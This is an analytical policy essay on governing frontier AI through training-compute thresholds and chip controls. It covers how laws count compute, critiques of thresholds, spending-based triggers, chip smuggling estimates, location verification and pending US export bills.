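| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | Total training compute | Further criteria on technology and risk |
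| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training compute | None |

The American state laws use two thresholds, one for compute and one for revenue. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A company becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier reporting duties, if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York, even in part, so renting chips abroad doesn't exempt a developer. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

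Under the EU AI Act, using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model creates only a presumption that the model poses a *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

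Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, partly by estimating compute that developers don't publish. The first model in its data to exceed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Based on trends at the time, Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Forecasts for the lower threshold are much less certain. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

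### What goes into the total

These laws count compute beyond the initial training run, which developers call *pre-training*. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that fine-tuning adds little, usually around 1% of the compute and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. Different companies may also fine-tune the same model many times, and each would have to recalculate the total.

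This position has become harder to defend. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on training after pre-training. Much of this was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts at a task. The 6*ND* formula undercounts this kind of training because the model also uses compute to produce attempts that it never learns from. Producing a token takes about 2*N* operations. If a model makes eight attempts for each one it trains on, the total per training token is about 22*N*, nearly four times what the formula gives.

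The gap can be far larger. In 2017, Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, by having it play against itself. The program needed about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves were useful only for training that particular version of the program.

They would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer can reuse for other models. Auditors can rarely tell which model wrote a piece of text, they point out, and nobody counts the effort behind text that people wrote. The AI Act's preamble, by contrast, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Act's approach seems better, despite the difficulty of tracing text to a model, because a company could otherwise spend most of its compute on having a large model write training examples and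 then declare only the small run that used them.

Compute is also harder to count when models are modified or combined. In California and New York, a developer adds each round of later training to the original run, so updates can push a model that started at 8 × 10^25 operations past the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. When a developer combines several models into one, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest, but they admit that a developer could use this to hide compute.

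*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists further questions that lawmakers would have to answer. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice? If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the compute that runs it count as training? If a model above the line invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses it for a model below the line, should the same duties apply to the new model? American states could answer these questions differently, so a model might fall under the law in one state but not in another. Current laws already differ in which operations they count. New York counts "integer or floating-point operations", but the EU's text mentions only floating-point ones, so read literally, it would not cover training done in whole-number arithmetic.

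### Does compute track capability?

The evidence for this premise comes from *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute clearly tended to predict better. Better prediction usually goes with higher average scores across many tasks. But compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

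Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique of fixed thresholds in 2024, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her evidence, which includes many small models that beat larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many. Better data, better training methods and new designs can improve a model without more compute.

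This comparison is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6*ND* formula, Falcon used only about five times as much compute. It was also an older model. Still, a fivefold difference is enough to put the weaker model above a threshold and the stronger one below it.

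The underlying cause is *algorithmic efficiency*, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this requirement shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. This range matters for the law. At a factor of 3, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in just over two years. At a factor of 60, the same drop would take less than seven months. *The Closing Window* adds that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, which would make rules based on compute unworkable.

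Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency gains aren't a way of cheating. A developer using a given method can't cut its compute without getting a worse model, whereas it can often adjust a model to score badly on a particular test. Efficiency also helps the largest developers, who have so far used the compute it saves to train still better models. Compute therefore remains a reasonable way to rank models built with similar methods at about the same date. But it is a poor way to define a fixed level of ability, because 10^25 FLOP produces a much better model each year.

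Compute spent after training is a harder problem. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did better the longer it reasoned. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the smaller version, o1-mini, which was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold and the former American one both ignore compute used for inference.

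It would be difficult to include inference in the same total. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7 × 10^14 FLOP to answer a question in 10,000 tokens. If it tries the question 1,000 times and keeps the best answer, it uses about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than one four-millionth of its training compute. A developer also can't know before training how long customers will let the model reason. Erben and colleagues conclude that inference by customers is outside the scope of a threshold for developers. That division of responsibility is fair, but it leaves the gap open. A regulator could narrow it by giving each model plenty of time to reason during testing, but would need a criterion other than training compute to identify the smaller models.

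Training methods that use little compute create a similar gap. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, yet these improvements can require very little compute themselves. When the Allen Institute for AI adapted Llama 3.1 405B, one stage of training on preferred answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the original training. It raised the model's average test score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2. No compute threshold for general-purpose models could sensibly be set low enough to cover that stage by itself.

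### Does capability track risk?

More capable models can do more harm if misused, and people rely on them for more important things. But risk also depends on many other factors, as Heim and Koessler accept. These include who wants to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions can cope with an attack or failure. The same model may become less dangerous over time if, for example, companies use other AI systems to fix the software flaws it can find.

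Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with rules on low birth weight in medicine and on obstacles near airports, where the measurement has a well-established link to harm. No comparable research shows that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The authorities chose numbers close to the compute used to train the largest models of the time. Cohere develops models and so has a stake in this debate, but Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point, and defenders of thresholds largely agree. An arbitrary number is acceptable for deciding which models to examine, but it would be much harder to justify as a reason to ban one.

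Specialised models are the clearest exception to this premise. A model trained on genetic sequences may help someone design a pathogen, with far less compute than a chatbot needs. The 2023 American order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological data, 1,000 times lower than its general one. None of the other laws in the table has a similar threshold. New York's RAISE Act covers only models with broad training data and a wide range of uses, so it excludes specialised models of any size. The EU's threshold also applies only to general-purpose models.

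A separate threshold for biology would fill part of this gap, but the risk may come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has a powerful general model without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. Each could look acceptable when tested separately, but together they might help someone plan and carry out an attack.

Some risks have little to do with capability. A small model can infringe copyright, reveal personal data or discriminate against job applicants. Heim and Koessler therefore think most AI rules should not depend on compute. The EU follows this approach. It applies its copyright rules to general-purpose models of all sizes and has separate rules for uses such as hiring.

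### Can anyone measure it early and check it?

This is the strongest of the three premises. No company spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run without planning it in detail. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer's estimate of the run's total compute improves as the start approaches. Three to twelve months ahead, the developer knows roughly how many chips it will have. In the last weeks, it settles the design using small test runs. A few days to two weeks before the start, it commits the chips and can predict the total with confidence.

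They recommend notification at that point. EU law requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The Commission can then prepare while training continues, typically for two to six months, but it has no finished model to test until the end. Early notice will be harder to define if developers move from separate training runs to continuous updates.

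A regulator must also be able to check the declared number. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both estimates, one from the parameters and one from the hardware. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The researchers would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something was wrong.

One recent declaration shows what a regulator would have to work with. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a new family of models, uses the hardware method from the EU's guidelines and gives a separate utilisation for each stage:

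- continued pre-training: 85%
- training on pairs of better and worse answers: 66%
- two stages of reinforcement learning: 35% and 56%

It also counts 32 extra chips that ran other models to grade the answers during reinforcement learning. The developers estimated these utilisation figures from smaller training runs. The 85% is well above the usual range, so a regulator might ask about it. However, overstating utilisation would make the declared total too high rather than too low.

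Comparing two estimates will catch mistakes more reliably than fraud, because a developer that wants to hide a large run can invent consistent chip and token counts. The comparison is also too imprecise to settle close cases. If the two estimates differ by a normal factor of 1.4, one could put a run at 8 × 10^25 operations and the other at 1.1 × 10^26, on opposite sides of the American threshold.

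A regulator would therefore need evidence from elsewhere. Erben and colleagues discuss several sources:

- **Electricity use** gives an independent estimate of how long the chips ran.
- **Cloud providers' records** show how many chips a customer had and for how long. This puts an upper limit on the run, but a customer can split its work among providers, and some developers own their data centres.
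- **Test scores** can reveal a model that is suspiciously good for its declared compute. A more efficient training method would look the same, so this can only justify further questions.
- **Employees** may report a false declaration if the law protects them.

The EU's reach is limited too, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues also found it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand cloud providers' records. The Commission can still demand documents from the developer. That may well be enough for a large laboratory with thousands of employees and a huge electricity bill, since a false declaration would involve many people and leave plenty of evidence. Finding a large undeclared run is much harder.

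### Moving the line

Thresholds need regular updates, but even their supporters disagree about whether to raise or lower them. A regulator that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability must lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. One that wants to study only the most advanced models must raise it, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold each year.

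Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that moves with the frontier and targets the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, arguing that at 10^25 the regulator will spend its time on older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggest reviews twice a year, with published forecasts so that developers don't face a new rule in the middle of a training run.

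They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. With xAI's Grok 4 at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The regulator wouldn't have to argue constantly about the number, but developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading company could change everyone's duties by choosing what to disclose about its own runs.

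The Commission's limited staff is a practical argument for a higher threshold. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. That is about one person for each of the 33 models in Epoch AI's count. A company with a two-year-old model has the same basic duty to evaluate it as the developer of the newest one.

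The EU has not changed its compute threshold since legislators set it in 2023. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. By April, the Commission hadn't committed to a change, even though experts and EU governments had asked for one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and delayed some of its rules, but the National Law Review notes that duties for the largest models kept their original timetable.

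Raising the threshold also has a drawback. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP last year may need far less this year, so a rising threshold would exclude newer models with the same abilities as those that recently worried the regulator. To cover such models, Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. This could work for a few models that attract attention, but it depends on officials noticing the models that the threshold was supposed to identify.

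### Counting the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on the developer rather than on a count of operations. In their sample wording, a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another figure or count only spending on compute. Ball later joined the White House's science office.

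They mainly argue that many risks come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer may fail to guard a secret training method, hire a saboteur or use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. It may also run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Similarly, regulators already supervise banks as whole institutions because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in one department can spread to the others. A spending test would cover o1-mini without argument over its training compute, since OpenAI is plainly a large AI developer. The list of companies that spend billions on AI also changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

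To apply the test, accountants would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as general-purpose AI research, which could be as contentious as deciding which operations count as training. A company could stay under the threshold by dividing the work among subsidiaries, unless the law added their spending together, as New York's does with revenue. The test also doesn't identify which of a company's models need attention, so a regulator would still need a way to choose among them.

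More seriously, a spending test could miss companies that copy others. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research compute budget. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a final run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million. A company with OpenAI's ratio would then spend about $700 million on research compute in total, and salaries would bring it close to the $1 billion line. But a company that copied published methods could train a model of the same size for much less than $1 billion a year and not be covered by the law.

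The two triggers would work better as alternatives, so that either high spending or a very large model brought a developer under the law. California and New York have combined them. A large company has no duties under these laws unless it has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, however much it spends. A small company with such a model has only the lighter duties. Combining the triggers protects start-ups from heavy paperwork, as the revenue test was meant to, but does little about the small models that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan.

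### What open weights do to the count

A compute threshold puts duties on the developer that paid for the original training, but on few of the people who later modify a published model.

Under the EU's one-third rule, someone who modified Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a computing cost of around $9 million, to count as the provider of a new model. Fine-tuning Covenant-72B took 1.3% of its original compute. At the same ratio, fine-tuning Meta's model would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/25 of the threshold. Removing only a model's safety training would take much less.

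New York's wording has a similar effect. The total for a model includes its original training run, so a fine-tuned copy of a model above 10^26 operations would still be above the line. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, so a small group that fine-tunes a downloaded copy would not count. This is probably sensible, because otherwise a student who fine-tuned a large open-weight model on a few rented chips could become a frontier developer.

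Some strong open-weight models fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute that would trigger the EU's rule, so neither DeepSeek nor the people who adapted its model had extra duties unless the Commission designated it. Volunteers' training runs use even less. Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run with a well-documented total, used about a twentieth of the EU's figure and a two-hundredth of the American one.

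The threshold is therefore most useful before a model is published, when the regulator can still require tests and safeguards. Lowering it wouldn't extend this control to people who download the model later. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP, 1% of the EU's current figure, equals about $70,000 of computing at Heim and Koessler's prices. It would cover many start-ups and university groups but still miss someone who fine-tuned a downloaded model on a few thousand examples.

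## Chips: licensing, counting and locating the hardware

A developer can hide a training run from a regulator, but the run still needs thousands of chips, which few companies can make. Governments can control those chips by requiring a licence for each sale, keeping a register of who owns them, or making manufacturers build in functions that report a chip's location or limit its use. Only licensing is in wide use. The United States uses it mainly to keep advanced chips out of China, so most of the evidence on chip controls comes from a trade policy aimed at one country rather than from safety rules for all developers.

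### Who could refuse whom

Factories print a chip's circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML builds. ASML could refuse to supply a factory, and the Dutch government has kept it from selling these machines to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, controls on equipment have limited SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to a 7-nanometre process, which TSMC introduced in 2018.

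An AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it.

TSMC then builds the processors that other companies design. It made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC could refuse to make chips for almost any designer, and only Samsung and Intel could partly replace it. But a refusal only works if TSMC knows who the customer is. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

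| Step | Main companies | Share | Whom they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | All extreme ultraviolet machines | Chip factories |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all high-bandwidth memory | Chip designers |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Over 90% of advanced chips (2023) | Chip designers |
| Design | Nvidia, with AMD, Google and Amazon well behind | Nvidia: more than half of AI computing power | Server makers and cloud companies |
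| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Asus and many others | No dominant company | Distributors, cloud companies and developers |

The US government has power over most of this chain, even the parts abroad, because its export rules also cover foreign chips made with American technology. However, the few companies at the top of the chain rarely know who will end up using a chip. The companies that do know are at the bottom, and there are many of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

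### Licensing sales

An export licence is permission to sell a particular product to a particular foreign buyer. The US Commerce Department has required one for advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022, and it tightened the rule a year later. The 2023 version scores each chip:

score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

A score of 4,800 or more generally triggers the requirement. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000.

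The policy has changed often since then. In April 2025 the department extended the requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it relented in July. By December 2026 it was approving some sales of the stronger H200 to China case by case, but no sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

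Sellers also have to work out which buyers count as Chinese. On 31 May 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that sellers need a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some officials thought Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries had already bought banned chips. Others disputed that the rules had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

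Licensing works well against large, open purchases. But once the chips arrive, the licence gives the government no further information about them, so officials have to rely on the buyer's honesty or on investigators.

### How many chips leak

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 *H100-equivalents* into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the speed of one H100. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. It is 40 times the number of H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, although the smuggled chips are spread among many owners.

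Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same flow twice. To estimate how many chips left legal supply chains, its researchers listed every case they could find in indictments and press investigations, together involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. After lowering the total for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then raising it for undetected cases, they arrived at 530,000 H100-equivalents.

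They estimated the number of chips on sale inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adding an amount for buyers who don't use dealers. The result was 700,000 chips. Because most of the inputs were uncertain, they ran both calculations many times with different plausible values and averaged the results.

Averaging the two estimates makes the result look more precise than it is. Its lower end is 290,000, which is higher than the lower ends of the separate estimates, 180,000 and 230,000. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the total in the list of cases. One involves the American server maker Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI treated the two as separate in April 2026, but prosecutors have since linked them, so the list may count some chips twice.

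| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, started from the estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its method. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

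Court cases give firmer evidence, though of fewer chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two others over a scheme to divert servers to China. Epoch AI valued the servers at $2.5 billion, and prosecutors specifically alleged in the indictment that $510 million worth had reached China. On 8 December the US Department of Justice announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao used front companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Shao and another defendant are fugitives. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Oreskovic notes that the charges don't accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement.

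The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists Operation Gatekeeper, a Justice Department action against chip smuggling in December 2025. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in US penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, but $252 million of that was a single penalty against Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment, not AI chips.

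Buyers can also get around the rules without smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutions buy the chips directly.

Nvidia long denied that smuggling was a serious problem. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and the company argued that nobody could build a large data centre from smuggled chips. The indictments make that denial hard to defend. The controls still have some effect, because smuggled chips cost up to twice the normal price and come without ordinary support. But if even the lower estimates are right, licensing alone has not stopped a determined country from getting hundreds of thousands of chips.

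### Keeping a register

A register would record the serial number, owner and location of every data-centre chip. The manufacturer would make the first entry, and owners would report each resale, move or disposal. Inspectors could then compare the entries with the chips in each data centre.

No government runs a full register yet, but Nvidia's records on Megaspeed show how one would help. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. An investigator could start with the remaining 50,000 or so, though the gap doesn't prove smuggling, since a company may store chips or install them later. Nvidia eventually put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list.

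Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a share *m* of an owner's chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* of them, chosen at random from the register, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

In Megaspeed's case, the missing share *m* would be about 37%, so inspectors who asked to see 10 chips would find a problem 99% of the time. If only 1% of the chips were missing, they would need to ask for about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a problem. They must choose the chips themselves and give little notice, or the owner could prepare for the visit.

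Chips can change hands several times, so a register also needs somebody to keep it up to date. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends giving this job to a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. That body would have to know where each chip should be, even after resales.

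### Locating chips by signal delay

A register contains what owners report. A location check tests whether the report is true without sending an inspector.

Satellite navigation is the obvious method but a poor one. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and that people can fake them. The favoured alternative measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

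1. A trusted *landmark server* at a known location sends the chip a random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the reply took.
4. It calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 150 km away for each millisecond of delay. Suppose an owner has registered a chip in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the server. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

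Real signals are slower, because they travel through glass fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely in a straight line. A slow network can make a nearby chip seem far away, but a distant chip can't seem close unless somebody has extracted its key. A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km, which includes much of China, but it may still be in Malaysia on a busy connection. Some chips won't reply at all, and their owners may have good reasons to keep a secure data centre off the internet.

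The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, first estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software-only location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 article from the AI news outlet Transformer, gives another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Both estimates are small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case.

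CSET has made the most careful assessment so far, comparing several methods by whether regulators could verify the result, how accurate and secure the method was, and how easily inspectors could repeat it. Signal delay and physical inspection did best, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and mailing chips to an inspector. CSET recommends a central system of signal checks, with inspectors following up suspicious results. It expects this to produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns of significant shortcomings that it thinks policymakers have largely overlooked.

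CSET proposes letting companies try their own methods before BIS makes any of them compulsory. A certified third party, rather than the chip companies, would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Licences that expire and records of work

Unlike a location check, an *expiring licence* would restrict the chip's performance. The chip would hold digital permission to run for a certain time or do a certain amount of work, and an internal counter would track its use. When the permission ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. This would also work on a chip that a smuggler kept offline, since nobody could renew its licence.

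The weakness is that an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time can try to tamper with the counter and the key. Existing chips were not designed to resist this, and major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, according to Transformer.

Yonadav Shavit, who later worked at OpenAI, proposed a third function in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* It would help find undeclared training runs, the hardest problem for a compute threshold. From time to time, each chip would save a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was training. Developers would keep a full record of each run, including its data, code and saved copies of the model. An inspector would then:

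1. choose some chips at random and read the fingerprints stored on them;
2. ask the developer which training run produced each one;
3. rerun small parts of that run to check that the recorded steps really lead from one saved copy to the next.

A developer could lie about a run only by inventing a record that passed these tests, which should be very hard. The sampling formula for missing chips applies here too. If a hidden run used 10% of a developer's chips and each of those chips kept a fingerprint, a sample of 50 would reveal the run more than 99% of the time. But an inspector can only sample chips that the regulator knows about, so Shavit's scheme also needs something like a register.

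| Function | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity | In products, including the H100 |
| Location check by signal delay | Prototype, demonstrated on H100s |
| Paid licences that unlock extra features | Intel has sold ordinary server processors with these |
| Expiring licence to run an AI chip | Proposal |
| Record of training work | Proposal |

A chip that can prove its identity needs fairly little more to support a location check. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* considers delay-based checks already feasible, because advanced chips can prove their identity to a distant server. The last two functions would need new tamper-resistant hardware or firmware and a good deal of testing. Governments could also require chips that run only approved software, but that would control programs more than hardware.

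### The bills in Congress

Three chip bills were close to becoming law on 9 December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included all three and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
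- **The Chip Security Act** would make companies verify that exported chips stay where they are allowed to be.
- **The Match Act** would press American allies to restrict more of the equipment used to make chips.

The Chip Security Act matters most for counting and locating chips, and its wording leaves a lot to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, up from 180 days in the 2025 bill. The mechanism could be a signal check or a periodic audit. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" needn't mean random, so an owner could clear up before the auditors came. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that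 companies' own attestations would be an option. If the department settled for those, the law would rely on the honesty of the owners it is supposed to check.

Nvidia was considered the strongest opponent of the first two bills, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). A year earlier, it had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill with White House support. The mood changed in November 2026, when Huang confirmed a past relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence.

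The industry's technical case had also weakened. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

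### Old chips and Chinese chips

A new rule does little about chips that are already in China. Nvidia could add location checks to many existing chips through a software update, but someone with smuggled hardware has no reason to install it. Supporters can reply that old chips lose importance quickly. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold each year, so within two years a fixed stock of chips falls to a sixteenth or less of its original size relative to those runs. That is a good answer to worries about new frontier models, but it doesn't address running or adapting open-weight models, which old chips will be able to do for years.

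China also makes its own chips. The Council on Foreign Relations made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still calculated that Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2% over that period, because Nvidia's chips are better and its output is growing faster. On this evidence, Chinese chips can't replace American ones across the whole economy.

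They don't have to do so for a single training run. A tenth of the assumed production for 2026 would be 200,000 chips, 12 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, though each chip is slower than the ones Meta used. Export controls can therefore limit how many large AI projects China runs and how many customers those projects serve, but are unlikely to stop the government from equipping one or two of them.

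Tracking could help Huawei if it makes foreign buyers distrust American chips. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that tracking could backfire if the goal is to keep America ahead in AI. In the same report, Jacob Feldgoise, who later co-wrote CSET's assessment, argued that trackers could deter smugglers. Both could be right. Buyers with few alternatives will probably put up with tracking for now, but the risk of losing them grows as Chinese chips improve.

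### Privacy, security and the reach of the law

The privacy risk depends on the function. A signal check reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about the data it processes. Checking Shavit's fingerprints is more intrusive, because an inspector has to see parts of a company's secret training run. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the verifying, how they would protect what they collected, and whether an agency such as the FBI could use it for other purposes. They cite Apple's 2016 fight against an FBI demand to help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the courts never settled whether Apple had to help. They propose collecting as little as possible, for example only whether a run passed a compute threshold.

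Added functions can also create security flaws. Nvidia has argued against any "backdoors" or "kill switches" in its chips, and Chinese authorities have questioned whether its products are safe to use. An attacker who stole the key to a location system could falsify some locations, but one who stole the key to a licensing system could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. The case for expiring licences therefore has to be much stronger than the case for location checks.

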